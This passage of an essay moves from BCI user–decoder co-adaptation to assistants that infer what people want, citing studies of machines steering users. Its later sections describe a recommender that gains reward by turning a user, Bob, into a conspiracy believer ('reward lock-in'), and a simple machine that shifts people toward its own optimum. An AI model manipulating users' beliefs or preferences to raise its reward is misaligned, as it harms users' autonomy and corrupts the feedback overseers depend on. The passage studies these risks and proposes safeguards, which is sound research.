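Shifting the signals and moving them apart both help with the old decoder. But shifting them only makes up for that decoder's badly placed boundary, so it gains the user nothing with a new decoder, whereas moving them apart still helps. A designer who looked only at the first column would count both changes as learning.

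The match between user and decoder can also improve because the decoder changes. De Santis and Mussa-Ivaldi (2020), in *Guiding functional reorganization of motor redundancy using a body-machine interface*, had 20 people steer a cursor with eight signals from sensors on their arms. Half used a constant mapping, and half used one that gradually turned towards the directions in which they moved most. After 18 minutes, the share of arm movement that reached the cursor had risen from 43% to 74% with the adaptive mapping. With the constant mapping, it rose from 48% to 58%, which could have been due to chance.

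Users changed by similar amounts with both mappings. Between the first and last minutes, their main directions of movement turned by an average of 63° with the adaptive mapping and 50° with the constant one, a difference that wasn't significant. The better match therefore seems to have come largely from the mapping adapting to the user.

In a new task, people with the constant mapping made movements closer to those they had developed while practising (34° away) than to those the mapping was built around (50° away). The people whose movements fitted the mapping worst moved their arms more to compensate, so a fixed interface can be tiring even when the user doesn't conform to it.

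### More information, but from which side?

*A theoretical framework for brain–computer interfaces* treats the idea that feedback changes a user's neural encoding as a hypothesis that still needs testing. It proposes a controlled experiment that measures how distinct users' signals are before and after a long period of training. The control group is essential because signals can become more informative for reasons other than feedback.

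Mutual information between the user's intention and the recorded signal has this problem. In one dimension, if the intended velocities have variance $S$ and the signal has noise of variance $N$, both Gaussian, the mutual information in bits is

$$I = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{E^2S}{N}\right).$$

If $E$, $S$ and $N$ are all 1, this is 0.5 bits. It doubles to 1 bit if the user raises $E$ to about 1.73, but also if the electrode's noise falls to a third, or if the intended velocities become three times as variable. A new decoder could make the intended velocities that variable by encouraging the user to attempt faster movements.

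Researchers often have to use the system's intent labels in place of the user's actual intention. Retraining can then make the labels fit the signals better and raise the score, even if the user does nothing differently.

### Tests that change one side at a time

The simplest test is to freeze the decoder. If control keeps improving, the user is probably learning, because the decoder is no longer updating. If control gets worse almost immediately, the user was relying on the updates. A slow decline over several days looks more like drift. This test can't show what changed before the freeze, so some participants should use a frozen decoder from the start.

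Restoring an old decoder can show how the user has changed. In the one-signal example of co-adaptation, the user and decoder moved from $E = 0.5$ and $D = 1$ towards $E = 1.5$ and $D = 0.6$. If an engineer then restored $D = 1$, the cursor's speed would jump from 90% to 150% of what the user intended. The same decoder gave 50% at the start, so the user's signals would have become three times as strong.

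If the user does better with the old decoder than they did when it was new, they have learned something that isn't specific to the latest one. If they do worse, adapting to the latest decoder has probably interfered with their ability to use the old one. Ganguly and Carmena's monkeys recovered quickly when their old decoder returned, which suggests that at least part of their skill depended on its particular weights.

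A test with an old decoder has to be quick because, according to Dadarlat and colleagues, the brain can counteract a rotated decoder within tens to hundreds of trials. The first few attempts are therefore the most informative. Drift in the recorded signals can also make an old decoder perform worse. To check for drift, researchers can record the same attempted movements without a cursor on both occasions. If those signals have changed too, the electrodes may be responsible.

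Waggoner proposes adding small random changes to the decoder. A similar test is to nudge the cursor at random and measure how strongly the user corrects it. The nudges are unrelated to the slow tension in the forearm, so the tension averages out instead of biasing the estimate. The nudges also add variation in directions that the task neglects. They don't solve the problem of a user whose response has a limit, but researchers can compare early and late corrections for errors of the same size. If those corrections differ, the user has changed, although fatigue or inattention could be the reason.

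Researchers have also used larger disturbances. In *Distinct roles of neuronal phenotypes during neurofeedback adaptation*, monkeys used a normal decoder and then one rotated by 50° or 90°. Ferrea, Morel and Gail (2025), in *Frontal and parietal planning signals encode adapted motor commands*, used a rotation in a three-dimensional task. If an animal has fully learned to correct for a 50° rotation and the researchers suddenly remove it, the cursor should at first veer about 50° the other way. This after-effect is good evidence that the animal has changed. But the animal also learns from a large disturbance, so it is a poor measure of what earlier practice did. Dadarlat and colleagues add that animals largely deal with rotations by aiming elsewhere, which doesn't require new patterns of neural activity.

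To test whether the change helps beyond the current system, researchers can train one new decoder on early data and another on the same amount of late data. If the late one is more accurate on new trials, the signals have become clearer, as with the contractions that moved apart. If only the decoder the user practised with improves, the user may have adjusted to its faults. The new decoders should preferably be of a different type, because decoders of the same type might share those faults, and they also need a live test.

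### When learning doesn't transfer

The last test is to ask for actions that the system never rewarded. De Santis and Mussa-Ivaldi trained people to reach fixed targets, then asked them to follow a moving one. By the end of the reaching practice, the group with the adaptive mapping was more accurate, even when the cursor was invisible for the first two seconds, so they had evidently learned to predict where their movements would send it. But both groups had an average error of 1.4 cm when they followed the moving target. The adaptive group's movements were only 27° from the mapping at the end of the reaching practice but 50° from it in the new task, the same as the other group's. The closer match seems to have been specific to reaching, though it didn't make people worse at the new task.

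Real skills can be narrow, so learning that fails to transfer isn't necessarily conformity. In another experiment in Rajeswaran's thesis, monkeys controlled a two-dimensional cursor by moving a hand in three dimensions, so only some of the hand's movement affected the cursor. When the researchers changed the mapping but kept the same plane of hand movement relevant, the monkeys learned the new mapping within a day and their learning generalized. When a different plane became relevant, they needed several days and the learning didn't generalize. Dadarlat and colleagues describe rodents that learned to control the pitch of a sound with activity in their visual cortex. The rodents could learn this with the lights on or off, but couldn't transfer the skill from one condition to the other.

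To identify conformity, researchers also need to know what assumptions about users are built into the system. If people using ReFIT gradually stopped making detours, even when a detour would help them, they would be conforming to its straight-line assumption. Researchers could then ask them to steer around a barrier, first with the usual decoder and then with one trained on recordings that include detours. If they succeed with both, they have only picked up a habit, which they can drop when necessary. If they succeed only with the new decoder, the usual decoder was limiting them. If they fail with both but could steer around barriers before, they may have lost that ability.

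None of these tests shows whether the change is good for the user. Someone who will use the same BCI for years may be happy to adapt to its quirks if that makes control easier, though the benefit may not last once the manufacturer replaces it. A skill that works with every decoder could still be exhausting. Khajehnejad and colleagues want researchers to treat fatigue, attention and calibration time as main outcomes, and measuring these would help here too. Researchers could also let people try two decoders without telling them which is which, then ask which they would rather keep. If people perform equally well with both but consistently prefer one, it is worth finding out what makes the other worse to use.

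## What carries over to assistants that infer what people want

Recommender systems, writing assistants and chatbots also infer what people want from their behavior, and people adjust to them. When such a system fits its user better over time, this may be because it has learned about the user or because the user has become easier to predict. An assistant can influence what people read, buy and believe, so adapting to one may change much more about a person than how they move a cursor.

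### Easier to predict, no better understood

Suppose a person has one goal, such as calling a carer, and signals it with four gestures, each equally often. Predictions are commonly scored by log loss, $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability the system gave to what the person actually did. The best prediction gives each gesture a probability of 25%, for an average loss of 2 bits. If the system got the person to use only one gesture, it could assign that gesture a probability of 100% and reduce its loss to zero without learning anything about the goal.

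A second goal, equally likely, shows when this matters. The uncertainty about the gesture splits into two parts,

$$H(x) = I(x; g) + H(x \mid g),$$

where $x$ is the gesture and $g$ the goal. The first part is what the gesture reveals about the goal, and the second is variety that reveals nothing.

| Person's habits | Loss of the best prediction | Information about the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Four gestures for each goal, none shared | 3 bits | 1 bit |
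| One gesture for each goal | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| The same gesture for both goals | 0 bits | 0 bits |

Going from the first row to the second could suit everyone, since two gestures are easier to remember than eight. A designer who looked only at the prediction score would rank the third row highest because its predictions are perfect, even though its gesture is useless.

*A theoretical framework for brain–computer interfaces* measures the quantity in the last column instead. It proposes as a law that, under effective learning conditions, the information that signals carry about the user's intention doesn't fall as user and decoder adapt, and levels off near the limit of the recording channel. A user who moved to the third row would lose the whole bit, so the law holds only if "effective" excludes that case.

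A system can gain from changing people only if its behaviour affects the data it later has to predict. Fitting a model to an old recording doesn't meet this condition, because it can't change the person who made the recording. But suppose engineers test several versions of a writing assistant and keep the one that predicts best. If one version keeps suggesting the same closing phrase and people accept it, the engineers will keep that version, even if nobody intended to change how people write.

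### A machine that steers people without modelling their wishes

Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, tested how much a machine can steer people by learning from their responses. In the preprint, they report three main experiments, each with 20 people recruited online. *Scientific Reports* published the work in August 2025.

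Participants saw a bar on the screen and tried to make it as small as possible by moving a cursor left or right. The cursor's position, $h$, ran from −1 to 1. The machine chose a number of its own, $m$, which participants couldn't see. The bar showed the person's cost, and the machine had a different cost:

$$c_H = \tfrac12 h^2 + \tfrac{7}{30}m^2 - \tfrac13 hm + \tfrac{2}{15}h - \tfrac{22}{75}m + \tfrac{12}{125}, \qquad c_M = \tfrac12 m^2 + h^2 - hm.$$

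The person's cost is lowest at $h = 0.1$, $m = 0.7$, and the machine's is lowest at $h = m = 0$. Chasnov and colleagues chose the formulas so that different ways of playing would lead to clearly different outcomes. The costs below follow from the formulas.

| Predicted outcome | $h$ | $m$ | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Person leads, machine follows | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
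| Each correctly anticipates the other's responses | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Machine's optimum | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the machine adjusted $m$ by gradient descent at seven different rates. When $m$ stayed fixed at −0.2, people settled near the Nash equilibrium. At the fastest rate, the machine copied the person's position almost at once, and people settled at the equilibrium in which the person leads. The person leads at this rate because the bar already reflects the machine's response by the time the person judges a move. Chasnov and colleagues note that the rate wouldn't have mattered if people had also used simple gradient descent.

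The second machine shifted its rule by a constant and measured how far people moved in response. It then chose its best rule given that response, but the outcome moved towards the third row of the table, which is better for the person and worse for the machine.

A simpler method did. In the third experiment, the machine used the rule $m = Lh$, which passes through its own optimum, and adjusted only the slope $L$. A person who minimizes the bar under this rule will choose

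$$h = \frac{22L - 10}{35L^2 - 50L + 75}.$$

The machine ran two 20-second trials with slightly different slopes, compared its own cost in each, and moved the slope in the direction that lowered that cost. It didn't use the formula or estimate anyone's costs. Starting from $L = 1$, a trial with $L = 1.1$ should raise the machine's cost from 0.020 to about 0.026, so it would lower the slope to about 0.88 and repeat the comparison. At $L = 5/11$, the person's best position is 0. Any movement away from 0 makes the bar taller, so someone who follows the instructions perfectly stays at the machine's target.

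After ten rounds, people's positions had shifted far from where they started and close to the machine's optimum. The remaining gap wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.07), but this is weak evidence that they had reached it, because the average position was still 0.7 standard deviations away. The preprint's statistics also look odd, since a t-value of 2.1 with p = 0.07 would fit a sample of nine or ten people better than one of 20. The direction of the shift is much clearer than its end point. Chasnov and colleagues found the same pattern with another starting slope, with nine different machine optima and with more complicated cost functions.

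Whether the machine harmed people depends on the comparison. People's cost at the machine's optimum is 20% higher than when they lead, though the bar they saw would be only about 10% taller because it displayed the square root of the cost. But their cost is a third lower than at the Nash equilibrium, so someone who had used only the fixed machine would regard the steering machine as an improvement.

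The experiment was also much simpler than using an assistant. People controlled one number, the researchers gave them their goal, and the machine's moves were hidden. If people had seen those moves, some might have worked out what the machine was doing and resisted. Most importantly, the machine changed where people put the cursor while their goal, a small bar, stayed the same, so the experiment doesn't show that the same method could change a preference.

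### Teaching people to give answers the software can use

Many assistants learn from what people say they prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare examples of a system's behaviour, and software uses their choices to infer a reward function, which scores behaviour by how well it matches what they want. The software then trains the system to earn a high score. Inferring the reward function requires a preference model, which is an assumption about how people choose based on what they want. If that assumption is wrong, the software can infer the wrong reward function even when people answer honestly.

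In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make people fit a preference model, whereas researchers usually try to find a model that fits people better. Their participants compared short paths in a driving game, where each move took away one point, a coin added one and reaching the destination added 50.

Suppose the car is 10 moves from the destination. Path A takes three moves, collects a coin and ends 11 moves away. Path B takes three moves straight towards the destination. The partial return model counts only the points earned on each path, −2 for A and −3 for B, and predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. The regret model counts the points lost compared with the best possible play, 3 for A and 0 for B, and predicts that people will choose A only 5% of the time. If people choose B because it is better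 driving, software that assumes partial return may conclude that people dislike coins.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of influencing how people chose between paths. They displayed each path's partial return or regret, taught people to calculate one of these measures, or changed the wording of the question. "Which path do you prefer?" became "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret. The table gives the share of choices that the target model predicted correctly.

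| Influence | Target model | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the number | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Displaying the number | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a different game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, then a different game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Changing the question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
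| Changing the question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

About 40 people took part in each group for the display, but only nine or ten for the others. Displaying the number requires knowing the true reward, so it wouldn't be possible in practice. Changing the question is easy but less reliable. In a version of the game that involved chance, one question moved people towards a different model from the one intended.

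Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that this kind of influence changes how people express their goals, not the goals themselves. They taught every participant the true reward and excluded those who hadn't understood it. Knowing the reward also let them check whether the software recovered it. In most comparisons, the influenced answers more often produced a reward function that led to near-optimal driving. This is good evidence that shaping people's answers can help a system learn what they want, though the researchers made these comparisons by looking at graphs, not by running statistical tests.

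There were two exceptions. Training people to use partial return raised the model's accuracy by 22 percentage points, but the learned reward functions were worse. This is probably because adding a constant to the reward for every move changes the totals of two equally long paths by the same amount, so comparing them cannot show whether the car should finish quickly or keep driving. The results improved when the researchers added 50 artificial comparisons in which one path ended early. After training for regret in the different game, people conformed no more than the control group, but the learned reward functions were better.

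People also followed a rule without fully accepting it. In the test with two games, participants rated how often they agreed that the better path is always the one their rule favours. Those who had learned partial return gave an average of 4.8 out of 7, compared with 6.6 for regret, yet the partial return group still followed their rule in 86% of choices. They were following instructions, which does little harm if everyone understands the rule as a way of answering. But an engineer who saw only the answers could mistake the rule for what the participants believe.

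### The case for shaping as training

Supporters of shaping can argue that no interface is neutral. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite earlier research in which people changed their answers when they thought the answers would train a system, sometimes going against their own judgement to teach it a norm. The question "Which path do you prefer?" leaves unclear whether to count what happens after the path ends, so two people with the same goal may answer differently. A designer who leaves the question vague still influences the answers but knows less about how.

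On this view, an assistant that teaches people to express themselves clearly helps them in the same way that training helped the Cybathlon pilots produce signals that were easier to tell apart. If people accepted no influence from an assistant at all, they would also give up its instructions, examples and useful feedback.

People may also behave more like a machine because it has found a strategy worth copying. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* compared all-human populations with mixed populations, in which the second generation of players learned from machines. In that generation, the odds that a person made the same move as the machine were about three times as high in the mixed populations. Three generations later, they were still nearly twice as high. Rewards followed a similar pattern. One person found the best strategy independently,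 and the moves of that person and the people who came after also resembled the machine's. A designer would therefore have been wrong to treat all resemblance to the machine as undue influence in this experiment.

In each of these examples, researchers could check the change against something the machine didn't control, such as a game score or a reward function they had written themselves. The case for shaping is strongest where such a check exists.

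### The case that shaping corrupts the evidence

The trouble begins when the person's own later judgement is the only check. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model a person whose reward function depends on a mental state, $\theta$, that the assistant can change. Training has to use somebody's judgement at each step. If it uses the person's judgement at the time, it maximizes

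$$\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}),$$

where $s_t$ is the situation and $a_t$ the assistant's action. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning implicitly do this when they count clicks, because each click comes from the person as they are at that moment.

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob objects at first, so the first exposure scores −100, but it also turns him into a believer who rates each later exposure at +100. Showing him the material $T$ times therefore scores $100(T - 2)$. If doing nothing scores 0, showing him the material scores higher whenever $T > 2$. By the end Bob is giving excellent ratings, so more feedback from him would only support the conclusion that the system had done well.

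Bob has stopped correcting the system because he no longer thinks anything is wrong, which makes this a harder problem than a biased intent label. When a decoder pulls to the left, the user still wants the original target and keeps trying to reach it, so the corrections are evidence of the fault.

Training on the person's original preferences doesn't solve the problem either. If Bob is already a believer when the system learns his preferences, the policy that best satisfies them will keep him one, which Carroll and colleagues call "reward lock-in". They also describe Charlie, who endorses unhealthy ways of thinking when he starts using a therapy chatbot. A chatbot that serves his initial views may reinforce them and prevent him from questioning them later. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that account for changing preferences, and find that each can either cause unwanted influence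 or make the assistant too cautious to be useful.

The mathematics also doesn't determine which influence is unwanted. Bob's numbers could equally describe someone who dislikes exercise at first and comes to love it. Most people would judge the two cases differently, but the reward functions don't capture the difference.

Carroll and colleagues show what some training methods reward, not how much a particular assistant changes its users. An assistant might never learn that influencing people increases its reward, or people might be hard to influence. Chasnov's third experiment makes the first possibility less reassuring, because a very simple machine learned to steer people effectively in ten rounds without any model of what they wanted. But that machine adjusted only one number and got a clear result after every trial. An assistant has far more possible actions, and the effect of each action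 on a person's preferences would be slow and hard to detect.

### How far the comparison holds

Sceptics can object that interface research is about a different kind of change. In nearly all the experiments with cursors and muscles, the researcher chose the target and the user accepted it. Neither the decoder nor the user could change the target, so a higher success rate has a clear meaning. In Bob's case, the preference that defines success changes. Findings about how people learn to reach a fixed goal may be of little use in explaining how they come to want a different one.

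The objection applies to reassuring and worrying results alike. Chasnov's experiment doesn't show that an assistant can change people's tastes, nor does the pilots' progress show that people would benefit if it did. People can also resist a chatbot in ways a cursor user can't, by explaining in words what it got wrong, asking someone else, or no longer using it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that most RLHF for language models compares single responses, for which the differences between their preference models largely disappear. They expect their method to be most useful for longer tasks.

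The gap is only partial, because Nikolaidis's guiding robot got people to take a different bottle from the one they had chosen. But the bottles didn't matter to them, and people would probably hold more firmly to a political belief or a plan for their health.

The measurement problem carries over best, because with a recommender, as with a decoder, a good fit isn't enough to tell which side has changed. Estimates of how much people will change don't carry over. Where a task has a result that others can check, such as whether a program runs or a train ticket is for the right day, an assistant can reasonably train its users to ask more clearly. With beliefs and tastes, there may be no such result, and Carroll and colleagues' warning deserves more weight.

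### Safeguards with some support

Interface research supports recording a person's goal before the system can influence it. Because people had named a bottle beforehand, Nikolaidis could count how many switched. Without that record, each switch would have looked like a correct guess by the robot. An assistant could likewise ask people what they hope to achieve and return to the answer later. This would show whether their goal had changed, but not whether the old goal should override the new one.

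Designers can also keep the evaluation separate from the training data. They can compare people who use an adaptive assistant with people who use a fixed one, which is the direct counterpart of testing with a frozen decoder or bringing back an old one. The comparison needs a measure that neither assistant has optimized. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' results suggest also asking people whether they agree with the pattern in their answers, since conformity to a pattern did not always match agreement with it.

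Slowing the system down can keep control stable, as in De Santis's simulations, but it protects less reliably against steering. In Chasnov's first experiment, the fastest machine was best for people because it followed them. The steering machine changed its rule only once every two trials. It could steer because each trial gave people time to respond before the machine measured its own cost.

For the same reason, a short planning horizon may not be enough to prevent influence. Carroll and colleagues describe it as useful but imperfect. A system that counted only Bob's first reaction would not try to influence him, but they warn that a shorter horizon can create other incentives for influence. Twenty seconds was also long enough for Chasnov's participants to adapt to a new slope.

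A more direct approach is to include the user's cost in the system's objective, as the game model of decoders suggests. The outcome depends heavily on how much weight that cost gets. If Chasnov's third machine had minimized the sum of both costs, its best slope would still have been $5/11$, and people would have ended up at the same point. If the person's cost had counted double, the best slope would have been about 2.1, and the person's cost would have fallen from 0.096 to about 0.026 while the machine's rose from 0 to about 0.094. These values are calculated from the formulas, so real people might respond differently.

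To do this outside a laboratory game, the system has to estimate the user's cost function. *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance* describes a controller that does so while a person performs a tracking task. With ten participants, its estimate of how much they cared about accuracy levelled off within about 15 seconds when they were active and dropped quickly when they became passive. This is encouraging for physical assistance, where effort shows up in movement within seconds. A person's long-term interests don't show up that quickly, and an assistant that had already influenced the person would be estimating the cost function from behaviour it had helped to produce.

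People also need to know what the system is trying to do. They knew this when HERB made spoken requests, but Chasnov's participants had only a bar to look at. *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (2024) used a similar game and showed some people only their current cost and others a small map of the costs around it. The choice of display can change where the person and the machine settle. Showing people what their alternatives would cost could help them notice when the system is steering them, but designers would have to test this, since the live display of muscle signals in the forearm experiment only confused people.
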